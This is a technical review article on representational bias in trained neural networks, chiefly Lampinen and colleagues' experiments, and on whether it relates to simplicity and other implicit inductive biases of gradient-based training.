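# Representational biases in trained networks and the implicit inductive biases of deep learning

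## The two kinds of bias and the proposed link between them

Representational bias occurs when some input features account for far more of a trained neural network's internal activity than others, even though the network outputs all of them equally well. Implicit inductive bias is an older and broader idea. It covers the preferences, not written in the training objective, that determine which of many possible solutions a network learns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured representational bias in small controlled experiments and suggested, in one cautious sentence, that it might be related to implicit inductive bias.

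### Networks with more weights than they need

A basic deep network, the multilayer perceptron, takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the values an input produces in a hidden layer's units are that layer's representation of the input. The training data specify only the inputs and the corresponding outputs, not the representations.

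Training adjusts the weights, among which the added constants also count. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers, on average over the training examples. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually small and random, and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most practical training uses a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

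To fit N training examples with q outputs each, the weights must satisfy qN equations, and modern networks often have far more weights than that. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the number of weights D exceeds qN, the settings with zero training error, where any exist, almost always form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. Its smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the loss (1 − ab)². Every pair with product 1 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a curve. Gradient descent started at (2.5, 0.41), almost on the curve, but its steps were too large for that steep stretch, and it came to rest on a flatter one. The loss is zero on both stretches, so it does not explain why the run ended where it did.

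One can read a and b as the weights of a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) compute the same function, but the hidden value is four times as large with the first pair. Solutions can also compute different functions. For example, a model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. If it is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2, the weights (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) both fit. On a new example with inputs 1 and 0, the first pair gives 0.4 and the second gives 0. When a network has spare weights, the training data thus don't determine its outputs on other inputs or its hidden activity.

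### Implicit bias and simplicity bias

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines implicit regularization, another name for implicit bias, as the preference over solutions that the training algorithm, initialization, parameterization and training path induce without any penalty term in the loss, such as the sum of squared weights. The example with target 2 has no such term, yet gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (0.4, 0.8), the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. This happens because the gradient is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the weights can only move along the line through the origin and (1, 2), which meets the set of solutions at one point. Zhao proves the general version by the same argument.

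Researchers differ on whether the term "implicit bias" implies a benefit. Chemnitz and colleagues reserve it for the tendency to find solutions that generalize to new inputs. Zhao warns against including this benefit in the definition, because the algorithm behaves as if it preferred some solutions, and whether that preference helps depends on the data and the architecture. The neutral sense suits the conjecture better because the preference most relevant to it can help or harm.

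Simplicity bias is the tendency to favour simple functions over complex ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as well documented. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a network can favour the simple hypothesis even when a more complex and possibly more robust one fits the data just as well. A natural test, which uses only the network's outputs, is to train it on images in which colour and shape both predict the label, then see which feature its answers follow on images in which the two disagree.

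Papers in this literature define simplicity in different ways. Marty and colleagues measure it by the length of a description, while most of the theory surveyed in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the weights or the rank of a matrix. These measures need not agree, so a link between representational bias and one of them would not automatically extend to the others.

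### Representational bias and its measure

Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition between features. In their basic experiment, a network receives a string of 32 bits and is trained to compute two features, each of which determines one of its two outputs. The easy feature is the value of a single bit. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd. The remaining 27 bits are noise. The two features are statistically independent, and by the end of training the network computes both without error on new inputs.

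The measurement concerns the penultimate layer, the last hidden one, from which each output is a weighted sum. For each feature the question is how much of the layer's activity a linear regression can predict from the feature's value alone:

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

In this formula, I is an input and φ(I) is the list of the layer's unit activities for that input, with each unit's average subtracted. f(I) is the feature's value for that input, also with its average subtracted. W holds the regression coefficients, one per unit for a binary feature, that bring W f(I) as close as possible to φ(I). The squared double bars denote a sum of squares over the units, and E denotes an average over inputs. The numerator is therefore the variance that the feature fails to predict, and the denominator is the total variance. An R² of 0 means that the feature predicts none of the variance, and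 1 means that it determines the activity completely. Lampinen and colleagues fit W on one set of inputs and compute R² on another, so R² can fall slightly below zero for a useless feature. Because the features are independent, their R² values do not count the same variance twice.

The regression predicts the activity from the feature, while decoding predicts the feature from the activity. A feature can explain little of the variance in the activity and still be decoded perfectly. Suppose a layer has two units. One switches between +3 and −3 with the easy feature, and the other between +1 and −1 with the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the features explain 90% and 10% of the total variance, yet the sign of each unit gives its feature without error. An output weight three times as large on the second unit compensates for its smaller activity.

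Representational bias is a difference in how much variance features explain when the network computes them equally well and uses them in the same way. The easier feature usually explains more.

### What the conjecture could mean

Lampinen and colleagues write in their conclusion that representational biases "may relate to some of the implicit inductive biases of deep learning". This is a very weak claim. "Relate" doesn't specify a direction of cause, "some" doesn't identify any particular bias, and "may" makes the link tentative. The sentence would be true if the two kinds of bias shared a cause or, on a generous reading, if they only resembled each other.

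The paper's discussion of earlier work also proposes that the effects of simplicity bias persist in the hidden activity even after a network has learned the complex features equally well. It adds that uneven representations may amplify other biases, which would make them part of the mechanism as well as a consequence. It also mentions a case that fits this account badly. On pictures of single objects, residual networks (image networks with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer) learn colour first, but shape accounts for a larger share of their activity.

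"Relate" can mean at least three things. On the common-cause reading, whatever makes gradient descent settle on a simple function when the data allow a choice also gives the simple feature more activity when the network has to learn both features. But simplicity bias concerns the choice between functions. In the experiment with two features, the data largely determine the function but leave the hidden activity open, as in the choice between (2, ½) and (½, 2). A common cause would have to affect both choices. A preference for small weights could do that, but a tendency that only made some functions likelier than others would not be enough to explain the hidden activity.

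In the mechanism reading, uneven representation is one cause of simplicity bias. Later layers learn from the activity of earlier ones, and a feature that varies strongly in that activity gives them a stronger signal. But unevenness at the end of training cannot explain why the network came to favor a feature halfway through. The unevenness would have to appear early. Otherwise, it could affect only what someone later trains on top of the finished network.

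The two biases may also resemble each other without being linked. A network has to compute a parity from intermediate quantities, and it can do so in several ways, so some of the activity that serves the hard feature may follow patterns that the formula does not attribute to it. The gap would then come from what the features require, or from how it is measured, and would not show a preference in training. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the related doubt that "bias" may be the wrong word for patterns caused by real differences between the features. They have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that the patterns bias the conclusions researchers draw from common analyses, whatever the patterns are called. This is a fair defence of the word, but it does not support the proposed link between the two biases.

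These readings are compatible. Training could produce uneven activity that feeds back into training, and part of the measured gap could still be an artefact of coding.

### Architecture and gradient-based training

A common cause in "training" could lie in gradient-based learning or in architectural choices, and the term "implicit bias" blurs the difference. Rudoler and colleagues use it for the effects of both. *Neural Redshift* (2024) lists the implicit biases of gradient-based optimization as one of two prevailing explanations for the success of neural networks, and adds that both explanations face growing challenges.

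One way to separate the sources is to remove the optimizer. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analyse a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until the network fits the training data. It uses no gradient, so any remaining preference for some functions over others must come from the architecture together with the distribution of the random weights. Some functions may fill much more of the space of weights than others, and random draws will hit those more often. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalize well have by far the larger volume. If it is right for a given kind of network, gradient descent is not needed to explain why that network generalizes.

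According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines the class of available functions and the optimizer selects one of them. This division is slightly too simple, because random weights make some of those functions likelier than others even before training, and the architecture also affects where the optimizer goes.

Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, treat a clear case of this second effect. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2, each weight can be written as a product of two weights, which amounts to adding a layer. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent from very small positive starting values now ends near the sparse solution (0, 1) instead of (0.4, 0.8). The gradient of each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a product near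 zero grows slowly at first and then accelerates. The product with the stronger signal fits the target before the other has grown much. The data and the training rule are the same in both versions, so the sparse solution results from the architecture and the optimizer together.

For the uneven shares themselves there are five candidate explanations:

- A hard feature allows many internal codes, and a regression on the feature's value alone may miss activity that follows those codes.
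- Among all the weight settings that solve the task, gradient descent may end in one that makes the activity uneven, such as the minimum weight-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.
- Networks tend to learn easy features first, and a feature may keep the share it gained while it had the layer to itself.
- Gradient descent changes the weights most along the strongest directions of the gradient, so an optimizer that treats all directions alike might leave more even shares.
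- The architecture may favour some features in the hidden activity before any gradient has acted.

The coding explanation would favour the resemblance reading, and the other four are compatible with a common cause. None of the five establishes whether the mechanism reading is correct, because that depends on how uneven activity, once present, affects learning.

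## What trained networks represent more strongly

### One easy and one hard feature

In their basic experiment, Lampinen and colleagues train a network with four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, to learn the single bit and the parity together. Each step of gradient descent uses all 4,096 training examples, so the updates have no sampling noise. The network learns both features perfectly, but their 2025 follow-up reports that the single bit, the easier feature, explains over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, while the parity explains only around 5%. Neither feature explains the remaining variance, up to 45%.

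In most runs, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the easy bit across four input units so that both features would depend on the same number of inputs. This redundancy alone did not produce the gap between the two features. When the bit appeared only once, the gap was slightly smaller but otherwise looked the same.

Principal component analysis, which ranks the directions along which activity varies most, gives a similar picture. Along the first two directions, the inputs cluster by the value of the easy feature, with almost no trace of the parity, which separates along the third. One direction would be enough for a binary feature, so Lampinen and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that the easy one takes up two. The parity moved down one place for each easy feature they added, reaching the sixth direction when there were four. Simplifying such a network by keeping only its strongest directions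 therefore removes the parity first. One network still reported the easy feature perfectly with two directions, but its answers on the parity stayed at chance until Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four.

Most units in the layer respond mainly to the easy feature, and even the units that carry the parity tend to vary more with the easy feature. The parity also relies on fewer units. Lampinen and colleagues rescaled all units to equal variance, trained a linear decoder to predict each feature, and found that the decoder's coefficients were concentrated on fewer units for harder features. This finding is separate from the small share, since a weak signal could also be spread evenly across the layer.

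The parity's signal is important despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activity that goes with each of a feature's two values, and added multiples of that difference to the layer. A shift along the easy feature's direction could flip the network's answer on that feature for every input without changing any answer on the parity. A shift along the parity's direction could flip every answer on the parity without changing any on the easy feature, unless the shift was extremely large. The parity's answers flipped after a much smaller shift than the easy feature's did. This would be expected if the output weights make up for a weak signal, as in the earlier two-unit example.

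Even in an untrained network, a linear decoder recovers the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy, and training makes that accuracy perfect almost immediately. The parity takes much longer to learn. While the network learns it, the variance explained by the easy feature starts to rise again, long after accuracy on that feature has reached its ceiling, and it rises most when accuracy on the parity is improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a "cooperative pressure". They divide by the layer's variance at the end of training, so their curve shows growth in absolute activity, some of which may simply come from the layer becoming more active overall. Still, the rise does not fit the idea that the two features compete for a fixed amount of activity. In one network that they followed unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most parity signal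 had carried the most easy-feature signal early on, and their easy-feature signal grew as they came to represent the parity.

Features do compete when networks learn four at once. Lampinen and colleagues drew sets of four features from five types of varying difficulty and trained networks on 128 such datasets. Each additional linear feature lowered the shares of the others, while additional hard features raised the shares of the simpler ones. Features of medium difficulty, such as whether exactly one of two bits is on, raised the shares of simpler features and lowered those of equally hard or harder ones. Accuracies did not always match in this experiment, because the datasets were small and the networks reliably learned the hardest feature only when the other three were linear.

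Even in this simple setting, the gap can reverse. Dropout turns off randomly chosen units at each training step. With moderate dropout and the optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the hard feature ends with a slightly larger share than the easy one, but only at full convergence. Earlier in training, when the network already predicts the parity quite well, the easy feature still dominates. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models, which usually stop training well before convergence, to resemble that earlier stage.

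### Rare features and late answers

A feature's frequency, as well as its difficulty, affects how strongly a network represents it. In another experiment, the networks learned two linear features and two parities. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in half of the examples, and the other in 10%. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all four, yet the rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common feature in effect receives more gradient updates, so the network learns it earlier.

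Part of this gap is arithmetic, however. Suppose a binary feature has the value 1 in a fraction p of the inputs, and the layer's activity moves by a distance d when the value changes. The feature then contributes

p(1 − p) d²

to the variance. For a feature present in half of the inputs this is 0.25 d², and for one present in 10% it is 0.09 d². A network that separates the two values of both features by exactly the same distance would thus show the rare one with 64% less variance. Only a larger difference than that would mean that the rare feature moves the activity less.

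The order in which a model gives its answers also has an effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using an encoder to read the input and a decoder to produce the answers one after another. The input was a string of 40 letters, and each of eight answers reported a feature of its own group of letters. The simplest features were whether one to four letters exactly matched a target. Harder ones were whether all but one of the letters matched, and the hardest were whether the number of matches was odd. Across 128 datasets, with the answers in random order, simple features explained more variance in the decoder's last layer than complex ones, and features reported early explained more than those reported late.

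Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature in the decoder at the position where the model reports it, whereas the perceptron's shares all came from one common pattern. The larger share of variance for early answers therefore need not mean that early features crowd out late ones. Later positions may also hold information about the answers already given, which would add to the total variance there and lower the current answer's share. Output position made hardly any difference in the encoder.

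### Brackets, sentences and pictures

The encoder also departs from the usual pattern. In the letter task, no feature explained much of its activity, but features that involved more letters tended to explain more. The departure is larger on tasks with more structure. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model had to report the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the maximum depth, the number of outermost brackets, and the largest number of brackets directly inside another pair. The type of the first bracket, which requires no knowledge of the nesting, explained by far the most activity in the decoder's last layer, while maximum depth explained the most in the encoder's last layer.

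Accuracy on these features was neither perfect nor equal, so the comparison does not strictly meet the definition of representational bias. Lampinen and colleagues found no clear relation between a run's accuracy on a feature and the variance it gave that feature, but accuracy varied so little between runs that they could have missed one.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar split with sentences from a small English grammar. The model was trained to classify each sentence by whether its clauses were nested or sequential, its tense (present or past), its tone (positive, neutral or negative), which nouns played which roles, and whether each noun was singular or plural. Sentence structure dominated the encoder's representations. In the decoder, the identities of the nouns explained the most variance, more than simpler facts about the same nouns, which the researchers attributed to the larger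 number of possible answers.

Depth and sentence structure may have large shares in the encoder because the model uses them for several answers, while it uses the type of the first bracket for only one. The model must work out the depth to find the first bracket at the deepest level, and the structure of the sentence to tell which noun is the subject. If this explains their large shares, the encoder results may not count against a general preference for simple features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that shortcut connections like those in residual networks favour features spread over a large part of the input. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

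The image experiments used pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes. Colour is the easiest to identify, since any one pixel of the object is enough to determine it. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, colour explained the most variance in the last layer that pools information over the picture, though its lead was smaller in the penultimate layer. Residual networks favoured shape instead.

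When Lampinen and colleagues put three objects in each picture, the two architectures behaved more alike. The networks had to classify one object and say whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. In the pooling layer, the properties of the single object explained more than the relations between the other two, and colour and texture explained more than shape. These differences almost disappeared in the penultimate layer, where the perceptron had shown its tenfold gap. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the task and the layer, even when its direction is as expected.

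### A network trained on photographs

All these networks learned features that someone had chosen for them. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, looked for features in a residual network with 50 layers that they had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They decomposed the penultimate layer's activity into 10,000 directions, about five times as many as the layer has units, and treated the strength of each direction in an image as a feature z. They then scored its complexity as

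K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(ℓ → z)

where the sum runs over the n layers they examined and I(ℓ → z) measures how much a linear readout of layer ℓ reduces the uncertainty about z. A feature that a linear readout can recover from the early layers onwards gets a low score. Detectors for sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks turned out to be simple. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

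Fel and colleagues applied the same kind of readout to earlier stages of training and found that complex features tend to become available later. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became available was nearly 0.5. They also compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. Beyond an early block of the network, the shortcut connections carried almost all the information about the simple features, while the complex features formed gradually across the layers.

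Their measure of importance is the average size of a feature's contribution to a class score y:

Γ(z) = E |(∂y/∂z) z|

Because y depends linearly on the penultimate layer, ∂y/∂z is a fixed output weight, and a feature's importance is its typical strength multiplied by the size of that weight. Simple features did not tend to be more important after the first pass through the data, but they generally were by the end of training.

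This looks like the perceptron result on a realistic scale, and Lampinen and colleagues cite it as compatible with theirs. But equally important features can account for different shares of the variance. In the earlier example with two units, the shares are 90% and 10%, yet Γ would be the same for both features because the output weights compensate. Fel and colleagues show that the network relies more on simple features, which is closer to simplicity bias than to representational bias. Their features also did not have equal roles to begin with. Colour may be more useful than whiskers for telling many of the classes apart.

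The parity of four bits is hard whatever the network does, but K also depends on where in the network a feature becomes readable, which changes during training. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each stage of training and found that the most important 1% became simpler over time, as they became readable from earlier layers. Training may therefore produce some of the final relation between simplicity and importance by making important features simple.

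Another problem is that the 10,000 directions are chosen to minimize the error in reconstructing the layer's activity, which favours features that vary strongly. Complex features with very small shares, like the parity in the perceptron, could be missing.

### Ease, frequency and difficulty in language models

The evidence for language models is even less direct, with one partial exception. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with about two million weights on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. Most facts appeared in only one of two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in the language they were trained on them in. When asked in the other language, some models recalled them perfectly and others only 40% of the time.

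The difference correlated with how strongly a sentence's language shaped the activity. Blum and colleagues compared activity patterns by cosine similarity, which is high when two patterns point in nearly the same direction. In the weaker models, sentences with the same answer produced more similar patterns within a language than across languages. The ratio of across-language to within-language similarity had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

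They then changed how easy the language was to recognize. In one comparison, the models read text letter by letter. One dataset was entirely in lower case, and the other had the same sentences with one language's phrases in capitals, so that single letters identified the language. Models trained on the lower-case text transferred facts better and separated the languages less. Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence that ease alone can give a feature more influence over the models' activity.

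Transfer also depended on how useful the language was as a clue. It was worse when Blum and colleagues added new facts that made certain cities or years more typical of one language than when they added the same facts in a way that evened out the difference. A model's activity continued to reflect the language even after the model had learned the facts and no longer needed the clue. These findings fit the perceptron results well, but Blum and colleagues did not measure shares of variance, and their models did not end up computing the same function.

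Several studies of larger models concern frequency. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training data are public. For each factual relation, such as that between a country and its largest city, they fitted a linear map from the model's activity for the subject to its activity for the answer. They then used each map to edit the activity and measured how often the edit changed the model's answer to that of another example. This success rate rose with the average number of times the relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. It passed 90% at roughly 1,000 joint occurrences in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo model, whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

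The models also recalled the common facts more accurately, so most of this evidence cannot separate how a model represents a fact from whether it can recall the fact. The relation between stars and their constellations comes close to separating the two. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model named the constellation correctly in 84% of cases, but the edits worked in only 44%. The model computes this rare relation fairly well but does not represent it in the usual linear form. This does not show that the representation is weak, because Merullo and colleagues tested whether one linear map fits, and a code that no single linear map fits could take up just as much variance.

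*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examines Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It reports that whether a concept has its own entry is closely tied to how often the concept appears in the data. For each of three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little under one in 12 million.

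That cut-off changes with the size of the dictionary, so it can't be a property of the language model alone. The order in which concepts get entries could still reflect how strongly the model represents them. But the autoencoders were trained on almost the same mixture of text as the model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* leaves open whether a concept's frequency affects the model or the autoencoders. The model may also represent a concept that has no entry of its own, since several related entries can express it together.

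Research on difficulty has mostly compared inputs rather than features. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the squared activity in a language model's last layer falls on its most active units. For Qwen2.5-7B, this concentration increased with the difficulty level of mathematics problems, with absolute correlations above 0.89 on three measures. It also increased when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplied a text that contradicted what the model had learned, or lengthened the input.

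This only loosely resembles the sparser coding of hard features in the perceptron. Lampinen and colleagues measured how many units a decoder needs for one feature across all inputs, while Jin and colleagues measured how concentrated the whole layer's activity is for one input, whatever features it contains. Jin and colleagues' models also got harder inputs wrong more often. In a transformer they trained from scratch on artificial facts, accuracy after 2,500 steps was 81% on memorized facts and 38% on the hardest new ones, while the top 5% of units held 29.6% and 30.1% of the squared activity, respectively. Because accuracy differed by 43 percentage points, the half-point difference in concentration is weak evidence of what happens when accuracy is equal.

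Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained separate small perceptrons on easy and hard tasks, which avoids the problem of a shared layer. The easy task was to tell apart very different classes of images, and the hard task was to tell apart very similar ones, such as handwritten sevens and nines. When they replaced every weight by its sign, accuracy fell to chance on the hard task but held up fairly well on the easy one. Hard tasks may thus depend on more precise weights, but the experiment does not show how much activity a hard feature gets.

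*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure closest to the one used on the perceptron. Shen and colleagues used regression to predict the activity of BERT, an older language model, and wav2vec2, a speech model, from known features, and measured how much less variance they could explain without each feature. In wav2vec2, a linear decoder identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which of the two explains more of the activity. The regressions showed that word identity and grammar each explain some activity that the other does not, and that how much the speaker explains depends strongly on what the model was trained for. However, the study did not rank the features by difficulty or frequency, and the models had not learned to report them equally well.

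## How much of the gap comes from coding and measurement

In Lampinen and colleagues' basic experiment, the single bit explains over 50% of the penultimate layer's variance and the parity about 5%. Some of this gap could arise even if training favoured neither feature. If the layer retains traces of the intermediate quantities used to compute the parity, the parity's value will predict only part of the activity related to it.

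### The share of a parity in its own code

The smallest example is XOR, the parity of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. Write the bits as x₁ and x₂, each −1 or +1, and take a layer of four rectified units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. The first unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 for the input (+1, +1) and 0 for the other three. The other units differ only in the signs of x₁ and x₂, so each fires for one of the remaining patterns. To get XOR, the output adds up the two units that fire when the bits differ.

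If the four patterns are equally common, each unit is on for a quarter of the inputs and has a variance of ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so the layer's total variance is ¾. Someone who knows only that the bits differ would predict ½ for two of the units and 0 for the other two. Each prediction is ¼ away from the unit's average activity, which is also ¼, and the same is true when the bits are equal. The variance explained by XOR is therefore 4 × (¼)² = ¼, which is one third of the total, even though the layer does nothing except compute XOR. The other two thirds comes from differences between patterns with the same XOR value. A regression on the identity of the pattern would explain all the variance.

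A linear feature loses nothing in this way. Two rectified units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), can code a bit x = ±1. The first fires when x is 1 and the second when x is −1, so x explains 100% of their variance.

For the parity of k bits, with one unit for each of the 2^k patterns, the total variance is 1 − 1/2^k and the parity predicts 1/2^k of it, which gives

R² = 1 / (2^k − 1)

For four bits this is 1/15, or about 7%. If a layer split its variance evenly between a single bit and a four-bit parity coded like this, the bit would explain 50% and the parity 3.3%, a fifteenfold gap even though training favored neither feature.

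That resembles the measured result, but the numbers don't quite fit. If the parity's 5% were a fifteenth of the activity devoted to it, that activity would make up 75% of the layer's variance, but the single bit leaves less than 50% for everything else. The layer also might not use one unit per pattern. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a natural way to compute their parity is to add up the four bits first. A layer with one unit for each possible sum, from 0 to 4, would give the parity a share of 38%. A network with four hidden layers might also finish the computation before the penultimate one. That layer could then hold the parity itself, which would have a share of 100% in the units that carry it.

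The coding explanation depends on how much of the intermediate work is still visible in the measured layer. Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps in deeper perceptrons. This is some evidence that leftover intermediates do not explain the whole gap, since extra layers give a network more room to finish the computation, although it may not use them that way.

### Codes that training finds for XOR

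For XOR, training can push a network towards the code with one unit per pattern. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn XOR in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, even when the two relevant bits are mixed with many irrelevant ones. The ideal solution in this analysis has the largest margin, which is the distance by which a network's answers clear the boundary between right and wrong, relative to the size of its weights. In that solution, each unit's incoming weights point towards one of the four patterns, and the unit fires only for that pattern. Training makes many units grow mainly in these directions. The proof doesn't cover four-bit parity or deeper networks.

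Smaller networks find several codes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 networks with two rectified units on XOR, starting from different random weights. The 296 that reached a loss close to zero fell into six types, and XOR's share of the variance can be worked out from the weights listed for each type. In two of the types, which cover 171 networks, each unit fires for a single pattern and XOR explains a third of the variance. In the other four, one unit fires for three patterns and has the same average activity for both answers, so XOR explains none of its variance. XOR's share for the whole layer is 1/11 if both units have incoming weights of the same length, though rescaling a unit would change this figure without changing the output. The task, architecture and optimizer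 were the same in every run, so the random starting weights can decide how large the coding effect is.

The type of unit also has an influence. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. When the clusters formed an XOR problem, the hidden activity matched the classes poorly, and the units came to distinguish between inputs of the same class. When the clusters were moved so that a linear function could partly separate the classes, networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, mostly discarded the differences within a class, whereas networks with rectified units kept much more of them. If these leftover differences cause the gap, it should be smaller with tanh units. Lampinen and colleagues found that it was, but only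 slightly, in their perceptrons.

### Counting every input pattern

Lampinen and colleagues tested the coding explanation directly. For each hard feature, they listed all the patterns its input bits can form (16 for a four-bit parity) and gave each pattern its own label. They then predicted the layer's activity from these labels instead of from the feature's value. Any quantity that depends only on the hard feature's inputs is a linear function of the labels, so the method works whether the network computes the feature through sums, single patterns or a mixture. The easy feature doesn't need these labels, because its value already identifies its input pattern. They applied the method to hard features ranging from simple ANDs of several bits to more complex functions.

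The gap remained large when the network learned both features together. It disappeared only when the network also learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature led slightly. Learning the hard feature first was not enough by itself, since the easy feature still led when the feature's value alone was used.

Coding therefore explains only part of the gap. We can't calculate a percentage from the experiment, because the effect of counting all the patterns depends on the order in which the network learned the features. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the two factors together explain most of the gap.

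The method attributes to the hard feature all activity that depends on the four relevant bits, including activity that plays no part in computing the parity. In an untrained network, which can't yet report the parity, the input patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature does. A gap that remains despite this overcounting is hard to attribute to codes built from those four bits. The overcounting also weakens the finding that training on the hard feature first closes the gap, since some of the activity that closed it may have nothing to do with the parity.

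### Codes that mix in irrelevant inputs

The pattern count can also miss variance in units that combine the parity with a noise bit. Suppose one unit fires when the parity is odd and a noise bit is on, and a second fires when the parity is odd and that bit is off. The sum of the two units equals the parity exactly, yet the parity explains only a third of their variance, as in the XOR example. The 16 patterns also explain only a third, because they leave out the noise bit.

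Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they followed one network unit by unit, they also found that many units carried some signal about inputs outside the two features, or about nonlinear patterns of the relevant inputs, and that this signal grew as the network learned. They suggest that some noise bits may have correlated weakly with a feature by chance in the training data, or that the growth is a by-product of learning.

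They argue, reasonably, that the linear analyses explain most of the variance and are enough to change the network's answers. But the two features' values leave up to 45% of the variance unexplained. If all of that variance encoded the parity, the two features would explain nearly equal amounts. The network would then have to mix the parity with noise much more than it mixes the single bit, and it isn't obvious why it would. The pattern count limits this possibility but doesn't rule it out.

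There is no general way to rule out computation that an analysis of a network's representations would miss. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so a regression on the features would find next to nothing. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so ordinary networks are unlikely to work this way, but it shows that a system can compute something without its intermediate results being readable.

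### Features with more possible answers

A different coding effect comes from the number of answers a feature can have. Suppose a layer gives every possible answer its own unit, which outputs 1 for that answer and 0 otherwise. A feature with m equally common answers then has a variance of

1 − 1/m

The variance is 0.5 for a feature with two answers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The feature with ten answers therefore has almost twice the variance of the one with two, although the units respond equally strongly to both.

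This fits the large share that noun identities had in the experiment on English sentences. Tone, with three possible values, also explained more than tense, with two. Lampinen and colleagues found the effect reasonable in retrospect, since each possible answer has its own output.

In the image experiments, the differences between properties were weaker when each property had two possible answers instead of ten. Residual networks still favoured shape in pictures of single objects, but less strongly. They favoured colour and texture over shape only when each property had two answers and the pictures also included two extra objects that the network had to ignore.

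The number of possible answers matters when comparing nouns with tense, but it can't explain the gap between the single bit and the parity, which have two answers each. It also can't explain why colour and shape differed in the original pictures, since both had ten.

### Measures that give variance less weight

One could object that variance is the wrong thing to measure. A linear decoder recovers both features perfectly, so there is no gap in decoding accuracy.

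Variance is a poor guide to importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that, after the third block of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, two of 768 directions capture 90% of the variance in the activity passed between blocks. But keeping only the eight highest-variance directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, ruined the model's predictions. The paper describes a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which the component with the larger effect on behaviour held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

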